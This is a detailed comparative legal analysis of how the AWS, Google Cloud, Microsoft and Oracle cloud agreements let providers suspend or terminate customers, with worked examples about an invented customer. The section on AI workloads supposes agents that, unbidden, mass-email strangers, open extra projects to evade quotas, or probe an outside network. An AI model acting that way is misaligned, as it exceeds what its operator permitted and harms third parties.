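# Suspension and termination clauses in the customer agreements of AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle

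## How a cloud contract is put together and how access can end

Cloud computing is the rental of computers, data storage and software over a network. The four largest US providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, which sells its cloud under the name Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Most of their customers accept, without changes, a standard agreement that the provider publishes online. Each agreement gives the provider the power to suspend the customer's access and the power to end the contract. A customer's exposure depends on how those powers are worded, which document prevails when two conflict, and how quickly the provider can change either document.

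Google Cloud lists more than 100 products for rent, including virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer, so that many customers can share one physical machine), file storage, databases, private networks and systems for managing encryption keys. A company usually uses many of these together, and they depend on one another. If the provider blocks the account, the company's website and payment system stop working, and its engineers lose the console they would normally use to find the fault. The company's data remains intact on the provider's disks, but the tools for copying it out are part of the same service. A business that owns its servers can keep working through a years-long dispute with the manufacturer, but a cloud customer whose account is blocked can keep working only if it has set up an alternative elsewhere. Section 2.3 of the Customer Agreement of June 1, 2026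 makes the customer responsible for doing so, including keeping backups (AWS, 2026).

The worked figures use an invented company, called the example customer, that pays one provider $60 million a year and stores 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data there.

### The ways access can end

Suspension is usually the quickest way for access to end. The provider blocks some or all services, for reasons ranging from an unpaid bill to a security threat. The contract stays in force, so the customer must still pay. Under section 4.2 of the AWS agreement, a suspended customer remains responsible for the charges it incurs, and section 9.3 of Oracle's Cloud Services Agreement does not excuse customers from paying during a suspension.

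Termination ends the contract itself. A provider can terminate "for convenience" without giving a reason, usually after a notice period. Termination is "for cause" when the provider relies on a breach or another event listed in the contract, and the customer then often has a "cure period" to fix the breach. AWS commits to leaving a customer's data in place for a while after a termination for convenience, but makes no such commitment when it terminates for cause (section 5.3).

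A customer can also lose access when a contract reaches its end date. AWS's Customer Agreement and Google Cloud's Terms of Service (2025) have no end date, so non-renewal is a small risk under either, although a Google order form for a particular product may expire. Oracle supplies services only for the period in the customer's order, so a customer can lose service without breaking a rule or receiving notice of termination. Microsoft also sells subscriptions for a fixed term, but under its Online Subscription Agreement it renews pay-as-you-go subscriptions automatically each month and pre-selects automatic renewal for longer ones.

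Permanent deletion of the customer's data can follow any of these events. Its timing is set separately and may not appear in the main agreement. Under section 1.15 of its Service Terms of May 11, 2026, AWS deletes data after an account closes according to the technical documentation for each service (AWS, 2026). Oracle also specifies the length of the retrieval period, during which a former customer may still copy out its data, in a separate set of documents.

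Finally, a provider may withdraw a single service from everyone. AWS promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing a "material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer is using (section 1.5). Google promises the same notice before discontinuing a service or a material function of one, unless it supplies a materially similar replacement. Google must also give 12 months' notice before significantly changing a customer-facing API, the interface through which a customer's software calls Google's, in a way that breaks compatibility (section 1.4(e)).

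The exceptions matter more than the length of the notice period. AWS may give less than a year's notice to deal with an emergency or a risk of harm to the services or to AWS, to respond to intellectual property claims or the loss of a licence, or to comply with the law. It must still give as much notice as is reasonably practicable. Google's exceptions cover legal compliance, material security risks and any change that avoids "a substantial economic or material technical burden", and Google does not commit to a shorter notice period when they apply. Providers often retire products because running them has become a burden, so a broad reading of that phrase would leave little of Google's promise of notice.

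The promise also covers only the discontinuation of products, so it doesn't protect a customer whose contract the provider wants to end. AWS can owe every user of a database a year's warning before discontinuing it and still end one user's whole contract on 30 days' notice.

The 12-month clause also doesn't cover products still in testing. AWS may end a beta service at any time and may delete the data in it (Service Terms, section 2.4), and Microsoft may discontinue its previews without notice. Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement has no 12-month clause for finished services either. Oracle instead promises not to degrade the services during an order. Some signed contracts give longer notice than any of the standard ones. Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts*, part of an online library of contract clauses, lists seven contracts with a 36-month notice for "Key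 Services", including Google Cloud master agreements.

### Which document wins

A customer who clicks "I accept" agrees to several documents at once, because the main agreement incorporates others by reference. These usually include terms for particular services and an acceptable use policy (AUP), which lists the uses the provider forbids. If two of the documents conflict, an order-of-precedence clause, normally near the end of the main agreement, determines which one prevails.

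AWS's contract consists of the Customer Agreement, the Service Terms, the Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) and a few lesser policies on privacy and trademarks. If they conflict, the Service Terms prevail over the Customer Agreement, which prevails over the other policies (section 11.2). AWS replaced the June 1 text on August 14, 2026, but ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks published terms, found changes only to the rules for assigning a customer to a country and to the layout of some tables.

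Google's contract consists of the Terms of Service, any order form, a Cloud Data Processing Addendum on the handling of customers' data, and the URL Terms. The URL Terms are documents on Google's website, including the Service Specific Terms and the Acceptable Use Policy. If a customer has signed an offline version of the agreement, the online Terms of Service do not apply to the services covered by that version.

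Microsoft sells Azure under three main contracts, and the first step is to find out which one the customer has. The Online Subscription Agreement, last updated in March 2019, covers purchases on the web. The Microsoft Customer Agreement is a newer general contract, and large organisations often sign an Enterprise Agreement. Each applies alongside a document of rules for individual services, formerly called the Online Services Terms and now the Product Terms, which also contains the acceptable use policy (AUP).

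Oracle's contract consists of the Cloud Services Agreement, the customer's order, a Data Processing Agreement and the "Service Specifications", Oracle's name for its hosting policies, manuals, service descriptions and security practices. Oracle publishes different versions of the agreement for different countries. The Oracle clause numbers in this report come from a June 2023 version for customers of its Bahamas company and may differ in a US customer's agreement.

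| Provider and text | Ranks first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Customer Agreement, June 1, 2026 | Service Terms | Customer Agreement | AUP and other policies | |
| Google Cloud, Terms of Service, October 13, 2025 | Cloud Data Processing Addendum | Order form | Terms of Service | Service Specific Terms, AUP and other URL Terms |
| Microsoft, Online Subscription Agreement, March 2019 | Online Subscription Agreement | Online Services Terms, with the AUP | Offer details for the subscription | Any other documents |
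| Oracle, Cloud Services Agreement, June 2023 (Bahamas) | Data Processing Agreement, unless the order expressly provides otherwise | Order | Cloud Services Agreement, with the AUP | Service Specifications: below the Data Processing Agreement, otherwise without a stated rank |

Terms for a particular service override the main agreement at AWS, but the main agreement overrides them at Google. This order of precedence can decide a dispute. Under its Customer Agreement, AWS may suspend a customer in material breach "immediately upon notice". Under section 1.4 of the Service Terms, except in urgent cases, AWS notifies a customer of prohibited content and waits two business days before removing the content or suspending the service. A customer could argue that it is entitled to the two days because the Service Terms prevail. AWS could answer that the two clauses give it separate powers and that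 precedence matters only where terms are inconsistent. That answer has some merit, so a customer cannot count on having the two days.

The location of the AUP also affects whether the provider can change it without the customer's consent. Oracle lists forbidden uses in section 1.3 of the main agreement and cannot change the list during an order unless the customer agrees. The other three keep theirs in documents that they can revise on their own.

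Section numbers are a poor guide to Google's terms, so it is safer to search by heading. In the October 2025 text that Google filed with a UK government marketplace, the definitions are in section 14.19, but the log of changes in Google Cloud (2026) puts them at 15.19. In the same text, Google tells customers who dislike new terms that they may terminate for convenience under section 8.4, but that section now deals with inactive projects, and termination for convenience has moved to 8.5.

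### How the provider changes the terms

AWS reserves the widest power to change its terms. It may modify the Customer Agreement or any policy at any time by posting a revised version (section 10). The change takes effect on posting or, if AWS announces it by email, on the date given in the email. Customers who keep using the services accept the change, and they are responsible for checking the website regularly.

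Besides the year's notice for discontinued services, AWS gives 90 days' notice of adverse changes to a service level agreement, which is its commitment on matters such as uptime, and 30 days' notice of price rises on services already in use. It does not promise such notice of changes to the suspension and termination clauses, except to small businesses in Australia. They get 30 days' notice, by email or similar means, of any change that AWS reasonably considers materially adverse to them (section 11.15). AWS can evidently give this kind of notice when local law gives it a reason to.

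AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026) has four entries between January 1 and June 1, 2026, mostly about postal addresses, definitions and which AWS subsidiary is the contracting party. Some older changes favoured customers. In April 2019, for instance, AWS added the 12 months' notice as a clarification. This record is fairly reassuring, but the log entries don't always show how a change affects customers. When AWS moved Mexican customers to a Mexican subsidiary on June 1, 2026, the entry looked administrative, but under section 11.5 those customers now have to arbitrate in Mexico City. AWS described its October 27, 2023 revision largely as streamlining the agreement and making it "easier to read", so customers would have to compare the two versions to find out which terms changed.

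The Service Terms change more often than the Customer Agreement and take precedence over it, so a customer that monitors only the agreement can miss changes that affect its access. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the version of August 17, 2026 introduced spend limits for accounts in what AWS calls projects and allowed AWS to suspend or close accounts that exceed them. The newest version ConductAtlas (2026) captured followed three days later.

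Google gives more time. For its cloud infrastructure, material updates to the Terms of Service take effect 30 days after Google posts them, and the URL Terms follow the same general rule (section 1.4). The delay does not apply to new functionality, to changes the law requires, or whenever Google notes otherwise, and this last exception is broad. For the office suite Google Workspace and two smaller product lines, material updates to the Terms of Service take effect only when the customer's order renews. An infrastructure customer who objects may stop using the services or terminate, though this would be hard for the example customer with 50 petabytes in place. A customer who stays has consented to the update.

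Google's log lists four revisions of the Terms of Service in the first half of 2026, mostly minor, and 11 of the Service Specific Terms by July 29. The version of September 2, 2026 made a substantive change. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026), it allows Google to terminate immediately for a material breach that Google reasonably determines the customer cannot cure. Previously, a customer in breach had 30 days to cure it. The newest version in ConductAtlas's archive is dated October 12, 2026, so anyone citing the 2025 text needs to compare it with the current one first.

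When a subscription under Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement renews, the terms on Microsoft's portal that day replace the old agreement (section 2(d)). A customer that commits for a year therefore keeps the same main agreement for that year. A pay-as-you-go subscription renews automatically every month, so new terms can bind the customer within a month. Microsoft generally holds prices for the length of a commitment but may change pay-as-you-go prices at any time upon notice. A customer with a Customer Agreement or an Enterprise Agreement has to check that contract for the rules that apply.

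Of the four providers, Oracle has the least freedom to change its terms unilaterally. Both sides must sign or accept online any change to the agreement or the order (section 19.2). Oracle may update the Service Specifications by posting new ones, but its updates may not materially reduce the performance, functionality, security or availability of the services during the order (section 1.2). It is debatable whether a shorter retrieval period would break that promise, because the period begins only after the order ends. The customer is also bound by the order and generally cannot cancel it (section 2.1).

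### How notice reaches the customer

Many of the periods in these contracts start from a notice, which can take effect without anyone having read it. AWS may give any notice under the Customer Agreement by posting it on its website or by emailing the address on the account (section 11.10). A posted notice takes effect on posting, and an email counts as received when AWS sends it, whether or not it arrives. The section does not limit posting to general announcements, so as written it allows AWS to post even a notice terminating a single customer's agreement, though an arbitrator might well reject that reading. A customer must give AWS notice by fax, personal delivery, courier, or registered or certified mail, and a mailed notice takes effect only after three business days.

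Under Google's agreement, both sides send notices by email, and an email counts as received when it is sent (section 14.1). For changes to the terms, however, Google need only post them. Microsoft's emails also count as delivered on the date they are sent, but the customer must write to an address in Reno, Nevada (section 7(a)). Oracle may send general notices to its customers through its portal, and sends notices specific to one customer by email or post (section 16.2). Its agreement does not define when an email counts as received, so the parties could dispute when a deadline began.

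The email address on the account is often the weak point. It may still belong to an engineer who opened the account years ago and has since left, and both AWS and Google make the customer responsible for keeping it current. Google Workspace and Google's cloud infrastructure have shared one Terms of Service since October 2025, and if a company's mail runs on Workspace, a suspension that reached both would take away the mailbox along with the servers. Using a group mailbox that several people read, hosted with a different provider, reduces both risks.

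## Finding what lets the provider suspend service at once

All four providers can suspend a customer without going to court, in some cases without warning. The first thing to read in the suspension clause is the list of grounds, but the verb before the list matters about as much. If a provider may suspend when the customer "violates" a rule, there must have been an actual violation. If it may suspend when it "believes" there is a violation, suspending a customer who is later proved innocent may not be a breach of contract. The rest of the clause determines how much of the service the provider may suspend and whether it ever has to restore it.

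### AWS

Under section 4.1 of its Customer Agreement, AWS may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it "reasonably" determines that one of the grounds listed there applies. Notice by email takes effect when AWS sends it, so AWS can email the customer and block the account in the same minute.

AWS may suspend service at once if use of the services by the customer or its end users (the people who use the customer's product) poses a security risk to the services or any third party, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, could expose AWS or any third party to liability, or could be fraudulent. It may also do so for a material breach by the customer or an end user, any breach of the duty to pay, or insolvency. The insolvency ground covers a company in a court-supervised reorganisation, which needs its servers to stay in business, although US bankruptcy law limits how suppliers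 can use such clauses.

The word "reasonably" protects the customer less than it seems to, because for several grounds AWS has to determine only that something "could" happen. To defeat a suspension based on possible liability, the customer would have to show that a reasonable provider could not have seen even a possibility of it. A company that hosts other people's posts, or trains a model on other people's writing, would struggle to show that. The phrase "any third party" widens this ground further. Read literally, it lets AWS suspend a customer whose product could get one of its own users sued, even if nobody could sue AWS. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, but nothing in section 4.1 rules it out.

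AWS can also suspend a customer because of other people's conduct. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS's own breach caused it (section 2.1), so an intruder with a stolen password can give AWS a ground for suspending the victim. If the customer learns that an end user has caused a violation, it must cut off that user's access immediately (section 2.5).

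Under this duty, the customer's best defence is to be able to block one user within minutes and have the logs to prove it, which removes most of the reason for blocking the whole account. AWS doesn't have to accept that defence, because it may suspend "any portion or all" of the services and has not promised to start with the smallest portion that would solve the problem. In January 2021 it suspended the whole account of the social network Parler over its users' posts.

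AWS may choose not to charge for the period after a suspension "unless your account is reinstated" (section 3.1), so a customer whose account is reinstated may be billed for the time it was locked out. The example customer's computing charges would largely stop when its machines stopped, but it could still be charged every day for its 50 petabytes of storage. It would also receive no service credits for the period (section 4.2). These are partial refunds AWS gives when a service falls short of its promised uptime.

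Section 4 is titled "Temporary Suspension", but it does not commit AWS to lifting a suspension once the problem is gone, explaining its reasons, or letting the customer export its data in the meantime. The Service Terms do give a customer with prohibited content two business days' notice, subject to the doubts about precedence described earlier. AWS may terminate if the customer has not fixed the problem after 30 days of suspension.

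### Google Cloud

Google divides its power to suspend service between two sections with different rules. Under section 4.1 of the Terms of Service of June 1, 2026, Google Cloud notifies the customer of a violation of its AUP and asks the customer to correct it. If the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours of the request, Google may suspend all or part of the customer's use until the violation is corrected. The 24 hours include nights and weekends, so if Google sends the request at six on a Friday evening, the deadline is six on Saturday evening, whereas two business days at AWS would last until Tuesday.

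Section 4.2 allows Google to suspend immediately in four situations:

- Google reasonably believes it needs to suspend in order to protect its services, its infrastructure or another customer.
- Google suspects that a third party has gained unauthorised access.
- Google reasonably believes that the law requires it to suspend immediately.
- The customer is in breach of section 3.3, which lists restrictions on use, or of the Service Specific Terms.

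How certain Google must be depends on the ground for suspension. Suspicion of an intrusion is enough, which is sensible because waiting for proof would leave the intruder inside. The last ground, however, requires an actual breach by the customer, so a mistaken accusation gives Google no right to suspend on that ground. The breach need not be material, though, whereas AWS requires a material one. Even a trivial breach of any Service Specific Term is enough, and Google revises those terms often.

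Google's customers are better placed than AWS's once a suspension has begun. Google must lift a suspension under section 4.2 when the circumstances that led to it have been resolved. If the customer asks, Google must also give the basis for the suspension as soon as is reasonably possible, unless the law forbids it. Suspended customers should therefore make this request early.

Google Cloud customers organise their resources into projects. According to Google's guidance on project suspensions, when Google suspends a project, running workloads shut down, users lose access and the owners get an email. Under the same guidance, Google can also suspend an individual user for violating its terms, and if that person is a project's only owner, it suspends the project too. A company can therefore lose a working system because of something one engineer did elsewhere with the same account. Giving every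 project at least two owners avoids this risk.

### Whether Google's 24 hours survive

Section 3.3(d)(ii) forbids the customer to use the services "in violation of the AUP". Section 4.2(d) permits immediate suspension for a breach of section 3.3, and section 4.2 applies "notwithstanding" section 4.1. Every AUP violation by a customer therefore seems to breach section 3.3, in which case Google can choose to suspend service without waiting the 24 hours.

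A customer that wanted to hold Google to the 24 hours would argue that this reading leaves section 4.1 with no effect. Courts and arbitrators generally prefer an interpretation that gives every clause some effect, and they often let a specific clause prevail over a general one. Section 4.1 deals specifically with AUP violations, while the heading of section 4.2, "Other Suspension", suggests that Google wrote that section for other problems. These arguments have some merit, but the one from the heading is weak because contracts often provide that headings don't affect meaning. The word "notwithstanding", which lawyers use to make one clause override another, counts against the argument from specificity.

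Another reading gives both sections a purpose and mostly favours Google. Section 3.3 covers what the customer does and what it allows its end users to do. Suppose a stranger signs up for the example customer's app and uses it to send spam without the company's knowledge. Section 4.1 applies because it covers violations by any end user. But the company has not obviously "allowed" the spam, so it may not have breached section 3.3, and it would get its 24 hours. If the company's own staff had sent the spam, Google could suspend at once. Because section 4.1 still has a purpose on this reading, the customer loses its best argument whenever the violation was its own.

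The customer's protection against suspension for an end user's misuse weakens once Google has sent its request. A customer that knows about the spammer and leaves the account open is arguably allowing the spam, so Google might claim the right to suspend before the 24 hours are over. The AUP doesn't settle this, as it provides only that violations may lead to suspension or termination "pursuant to the Agreement". The example customer can reasonably plan on having most of a day to deal with an end user's misuse, but it should assume it will have no time to fix its own violations.

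The two sections had the same substance in Google Cloud's terms of October 13, 2025, and Google has reissued the terms several times since, so it is unlikely to correct the overlap soon. Google Cloud's change log also records an update to section 4.2 on July 12, 2023, concerning Google's ability to protect its services, its infrastructure and other customers.

### Microsoft

Section 3(c) of Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement protects a paying customer more than the other three clauses do. Microsoft may suspend service if this is reasonably needed to prevent unauthorised access to customer data, or if the customer doesn't pay, breaks the AUP or any other term, or doesn't respond to a claim of infringement within a reasonable time. Unlike AWS, Microsoft has no general ground based on possible liability. Most of its grounds are also matters of fact that an outsider could check afterwards.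 However, "any other term" is broad, and, as with Google, the breach need not be material.

The infringement ground could matter to a company that trains AI models on copyrighted work. Section 5 requires the customer to defend Microsoft against third parties' claims that the customer's data infringes their rights, and a model developer may receive many such claims. The developer can avoid suspension on this ground by answering the claims within a reasonable time, even if it loses them, which mainly requires having someone check for them.

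When one of the grounds exists, Microsoft may suspend only the "minimum necessary part" of the services, and only for as long as the ground lasts. It must give notice first unless it reasonably believes it needs to act immediately. Because of the limit on scope, a customer that admits the breach can still dispute how much Microsoft suspended. If one test system has broken the AUP, Microsoft would find it hard to justify blocking the company's payroll database as well. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off part of a customer's services when it disabled a set of services for an Israeli military unit.

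Some customers lack these protections. Microsoft may suspend free and trial subscriptions immediately and without notice, which should concern any company that runs a working product on one. Under section 2(e), Microsoft may also check at any time whether a buyer of an academic, government or nonprofit offer is eligible for it, and suspend the service if not. This power is separate from section 3(c), so the limits on notice and scope do not clearly apply to it. A start-up that has left its university but still uses the university's discounted subscription could lose service this way.

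A customer with a Microsoft Customer Agreement or an Enterprise Agreement should check the suspension clause in that agreement, because the "minimum necessary part" limit and the 30 days for non-payment may not apply. The customer also needs the Product Terms to find out what counts as an AUP violation.

### Oracle

Oracle sets the lowest standard for the belief that justifies suspension, and makes the most useful promise about data. Under section 9.3 of the June 2023 agreement, Oracle may suspend access "if we believe" that a ground exists. The word "reasonably", which AWS uses, does not appear before "believe". A court would probably still expect Oracle to hold the belief honestly, but an honest belief can be careless, and a customer would find it hard to prove that a belief was insincere.

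Oracle's grounds are somewhat narrower than AWS's. Oracle must believe that there is a "significant" threat to the services or to content, data or applications in them, that the customer or its users are using the services to commit an illegal act, that there is a violation of the AUP, or that the customer gave false account or payment details or had a digital payment refused. A minor security risk that meets AWS's wording might therefore not meet Oracle's. Oracle gives advance notice when this is reasonably practicable and lawful. Where a service has the technical capability, Oracle uses reasonable efforts to suspend only the part connected with the problem. It also promises reasonable efforts to restore the services promptly, but only after Oracle determines that the customer's problem is over.

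During a suspension, Oracle "will make Your Content (as it existed on the suspension date) available". None of the other three makes this promise in its suspension clause. With that access, the example customer could start rebuilding elsewhere while disputing the cause of the suspension with Oracle. But Oracle does not specify how quickly or by what method it will provide the content, so a slow download link might satisfy the wording and still be of little use to a customer with 50 petabytes to move.

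The customer also has to keep paying during a suspension. At $60 million a year, the example customer would owe about $164,000 for each day of suspension, or $1.6 million for ten days. The rule covers "any suspension under this Section", so a customer could argue that it doesn't owe the money if Oracle didn't genuinely believe that any of the grounds applied. That argument would probably fail if Oracle was only mistaken.

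### The four clauses compared

| | AWS, June 1, 2026 | Google Cloud, June 1, 2026 | Microsoft Online Subscription Agreement, March 2019 | Oracle, June 2023 (Bahamas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Security risk; possible harm, liability or fraud; material breach; unpaid bill; insolvency | AUP violation; protection of services or customers; intrusion; legal duty; any breach of section 3.3 or the Service Specific Terms; late payment | Protection of customer data; unanswered infringement claim; unpaid bill; breach of the AUP or any other term | Significant threat; illegal act; AUP violation; false details or refused digital payment |
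| Standard of belief | Reasonable determination, often of a possibility | Suspicion, reasonable belief or actual breach, depending on the ground | Mostly an actual breach or need | Belief |
| Advance notice | None required beyond notice at the moment of suspension | 24 hours for AUP violations, unless section 4.2 applies | Yes, unless Microsoft reasonably believes it must act immediately; 30 days for non-payment | When reasonably practicable and lawful |
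| Scope | Any part or all | Any part or all | Minimum necessary part | Reasonable efforts to limit it, where the service allows |
| Charges during suspension | Customer owes what AWS bills; no service credits | No special rule in section 4; the duty to pay is non-cancellable | No special rule in section 3(c) | Continue |
| Access to data | No promise | No promise in section 4 | No promise in section 3(c) | Yes, as the data stood on the suspension date |
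| Duty to restore | None stated | Once the customer corrects the violation or the circumstances are resolved | Suspension lasts only while the ground exists | Reasonable efforts, after Oracle decides the issue is resolved |

AWS leaves itself the most freedom in nearly every row. Among the other three, the best choice depends on which risk worries the customer most. Microsoft's terms are best for a customer worried about losing everything over a fault in a single system. A customer that could not survive a week without its data has more reason to value Oracle's.

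### Unpaid and disputed bills

A solvent company can lose service over an unpaid bill because its card has expired or because it thinks the invoice is wrong. If the example customer receives a monthly bill for $5 million, disputes $300,000 and pays the rest, the consequences vary a good deal by provider.

Withholding the disputed sum from AWS is risky. Customers must pay "without setoff or counterclaim" (section 3.1), so even a customer with a good case may be in breach of its duty to pay, and AWS may then suspend all of the customer's services on notice. AWS may also charge interest of 1.5% a month ($4,500 on the disputed sum), though losing the account would be far worse. It is safer to pay in full and dispute the charge afterwards.

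Google allows the customer to withhold the $300,000, and doesn't treat it as late, if the customer submits the dispute in good faith before the payment is due. If the customer submits the dispute a day after the due date, the payment is late, and section 2.4 allows Google to suspend the services for "any late payment". Google promises no notice or grace period for this. Its duty under section 4.2 to lift suspensions doesn't cover suspensions under section 2.4, although Google would have little reason to turn away a customer that had paid.

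Microsoft must give at least 30 days' notice before suspending for non-payment, so the example customer would have a month to settle the dispute or pay. Under section 9.3 of Oracle's agreement, an unpaid invoice is not by itself a ground for suspension. But under section 9.4, which deals mainly with termination, a customer that fails to correct a material breach within 30 days of Oracle's written notice is in default and "may not use" the services it ordered. This has much the same effect as a suspension. Because Oracle's fees are due 30 days after the invoice date, it could begin roughly 60 days after that date. Oracle promises to keep content available during a "suspension period", but it could argue that a default does not count as one.

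In September 2026 Google went further and gave itself the right to suspend customers that have not yet missed a payment. ConductAtlas compared the September 2 version with the earlier one and found a new ground for suspension in section 2.4. Google may now suspend all or part of a customer's use if the customer has a "Delayed Authorization Form of Payment" and Google reasonably determines that it "poses a risk of non-payment". The earlier wording in the comparison matches Google's own June 1 text, which is some reason to trust the new wording too. A customer relying on the new wording should still read Google's live page. Under the usual 30-day rule, the change would have applied to infrastructure customers from about October 2.

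A delayed authorisation form of payment is one that isn't authorised when the customer initiates it, "such as bank account transfers". This definition covers more than the people Google probably had in mind, who run up large bills and pay by a bank debit that later fails. A company that pays $5 million a month is unlikely to use a credit card, so the new ground could cover many large customers who pay by bank transfer, if Google reasonably believes they pose a risk of non-payment. Under section 2.1, on billing, Google must assess that risk using "objective criteria" and its own policies. The new sentence in section 2.4 doesn't repeat this condition, even though the consequence is more serious.

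In October 2025, Google's terms let it respond to a risk of non-payment by billing more often. The June 2026 terms also let it require such a customer to buy credits in advance. Google introduced paid credits on March 24, 2026, according to its log. In September, it added the right to suspend service. A customer whose credit rating has fallen, or whose investors have just withdrawn from a funding round, would do well to ask Google how it assesses the risk before Google raises the subject.

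### Rules that reach AI workloads and agents

A provider can suspend an AI company without having a rule about AI. AWS can suspend for possible liability or possible harm to systems, which would cover many disputes over a model or its output. At Microsoft, Google and Oracle, whether the provider can suspend depends more on its acceptable use policy, and some of the older prohibitions in these policies fit AI surprisingly well.

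Google's AUP forbids use of the services for an "infringing" purpose, including violating the intellectual property rights of others. Courts can differ, between countries and from case to case, on whether training a model on copyrighted books or images infringes those rights. Section 4.1 applies when Google "becomes aware" of a violation, and Google does not have to wait for a judgment. In practice, Google would first decide whether there was a violation, and the customer would contest that decision later, while its machines were switched off. The AUP also prohibits using Google's cloud to access another Google product in breach of that product's terms. A company that collects training data by running an automated program on Google's cloud could break this rule if the program copied material from another Google product without permission.

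Google's AUP can restrict AI safety testing because it forbids testing the services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities, or to evade filtering capabilities", unless the agreement expressly permits it. A standard way to test a model's safeguards is to try to make it produce forbidden output. The ban applies to Google's services, so a company may test its own model on machines rented from Google without breaking the rule. The same test on a model that Google supplies as a service looks like a violation, so the tester should get written permission first.

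Oracle's AUP, section 1.3 of its agreement, similarly bans vulnerability testing of its services without prior written approval. It also forbids customers to "publish any material that is false", with no exception for mistakes. Language models regularly produce false statements, so almost any company that offers a public chatbot on Oracle's cloud will eventually break this rule if Oracle applies it literally. Oracle is unlikely to suspend a good customer over a chatbot's wrong answer about train times. But such violations give Oracle a ready justification if it wants to suspend a customer for another reason, and it needs only to believe that a violation exists.

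A better-known restriction in Oracle's agreement, section 3.4(b), forbids using the services to build products that compete with Oracle "directly or indirectly", which an AI developer could easily end up doing. But this ban is outside the AUP, so it does not directly give Oracle grounds to suspend service. The customer would normally have 30 days to correct a breach under section 9.4.

AI agents can make it unclear who committed a violation. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, with little supervision. Google's AUP expressly applies to customers' use of agents, but most of its prohibitions concern a purpose, such as using the services to send spam. A customer whose sales agent decides by itself to email 100,000 strangers could argue that it never used the services for that purpose. Google could answer that the customer set the agent to work and is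 responsible for how it does the job. I think most arbitrators would side with Google, at least once the customer has seen a few such emails and left the agent running.

The same difficulty is greater with the rules on quotas. Section 3.3 of Google's terms forbids use "in a manner intended to" avoid fees or get around usage limits, for instance by creating extra projects. AWS has a similar ban in section 6.4. An agent that reaches a quota halfway through a task might open a second project to finish it, even though no one at the company intended that. The contracts don't specify whether the agent's goal counts as the customer's intention. The customer can avoid the question by denying its agents permission to create projects or accounts.

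Google has since extended section 3.3 to AI agents. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the October 12, 2026 version, customers may not use agents for any of the restricted purposes, including violating the AUP, avoiding fees and mining cryptocurrency without approval. The summary paraphrases Google's wording, so the details need checking against the original. An agent's misconduct is now easier to treat as the customer's own breach of section 3.3 than as a third party's AUP violation, and Google can suspend service for such a breach without first allowing the 24 hours.

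Google and Oracle also monitor for violations. Google uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services, and if they flag a potential violation, it may log the customer's prompts (the instructions given to the model) to determine whether one occurred. Google added this provision, section 4.3, on October 17, 2024. Its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* provides for additional monitoring of projects that use what Google calls Advanced AI, to detect potential breaches of the AUP and other use restrictions. Oracle continuously monitors its services for AUP violations, but under section 11.1 it does not monitor software that customers bring, which would include a customer's own model.

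A warning from one of Google's tools justifies logging and review, but it does not prove a breach, so it shouldn't be enough for a suspension under section 4.2(d). It could be enough under section 4.2(a) if it gave Google a reasonable belief that other customers were in danger. Google does not promise in section 4 that a person will look at the evidence before it suspends service.

Suppose one of the example customer's agents starts probing a company's network for weaknesses early on a Saturday, and the company uses none of the four providers. AWS could suspend the customer's whole account as soon as it had emailed the customer, because the agent poses a security risk to a third party. Google's right to protect its services and customers doesn't cover outsiders, so Google would have to show a breach of section 3.3, rely on a legal duty to act immediately, or allow the 24 hours. Microsoft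 could probably justify skipping the notice, but it could suspend only the part of the service the agent was using. Oracle could suspend service if it believed the probing was illegal, but would then have to make the customer's data available while the customer worked out what the agent had done.

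## Finding when the provider can end the contract

A suspended customer still has a contract and can press the provider to restore service, but after termination it can usually argue only about its data and money. Termination for convenience is the first ground to check when judging a customer's exposure, because it limits the value of the customer's other protections. A provider that can end the contract on 30 days' notice without a reason needs another ground, such as breach, only if it wants to leave sooner or on terms that are worse for the customer.

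### Termination without a reason

AWS can end its Customer Agreement for any reason by giving at least 30 days' notice (section 5.2(a)). The notice must include a termination date that complies with this period (section 5.1), so a customer given only three weeks can object that the notice is invalid. This would gain the customer a few weeks at most, because AWS could then send a corrected notice. The customer may also leave for any reason, by giving notice and closing its account. Termination would be harder on the customer, which would have to rebuild its systems elsewhere, than on AWS, which would lose one customer among a great many.

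Google's right to terminate for convenience is in section 8.5 of the October 2025 terms, which also requires 30 days' written notice. The right covers only the cloud platform and technical support. If Google uses it, the customer's existing orders for Google Workspace and two smaller product lines continue until they expire or someone terminates them separately, so a company could lose its servers but keep its email. Google may also terminate "any applicable Order Form" for convenience, so an order form for the cloud platform protects a customer less than it might expect. However, the order form takes precedence over the Terms of Service, so a customer can protect itself by having the form exclude this right.

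Courts may well enforce such a clause as written. In August 2026 a court ruled for Google in a class action over its decision to end the free version of Google Apps, its former office suite. According to Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, the contracts allowed Google to stop providing the software to any user "at any time and for any reason". The court held that this right defeated the breach of contract claim, and the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law failed with it. The case concerned a free product, and a court might examine more closely a provider's decision to cut off a customer paying $60 million a year. But California law also governs Google's cloud terms for most private customers, and the words "for any reason" make it hard to argue that the provider's motive matters.

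When Microsoft can end the contract depends on which agreement the customer has. A UK reseller publishes an undated copy of the Microsoft Customer Agreement, governed by Irish law, that lets either side terminate without cause on 60 days' notice. Subscriptions then continue for the rest of their current period. If Microsoft gave notice one month into a one-year subscription, the customer would keep the service for the other eleven months. Pay-as-you-go customers benefit much less, because a usage-billed subscription normally lasts only one billing period. They can count on 60 days and perhaps part of another month. US customers have a different version of the agreement and should check that it contains the same clause.

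The March 2019 text of the older Online Subscription Agreement lets Microsoft end only free, trial and similar limited offers without a reason, and it may do so immediately and without notice. But Microsoft could extend that right to pay-as-you-go subscriptions within weeks, because their terms can change at each monthly renewal.

Oracle's June 2023 agreement gives Oracle no right to end an order for convenience. This is the strongest protection in any of the standard agreements, though US customers should confirm that their own version includes it. The protection lasts only until the order ends, when Oracle can decline to renew, so a customer two months from the end of a three-year order has two months of protection left.

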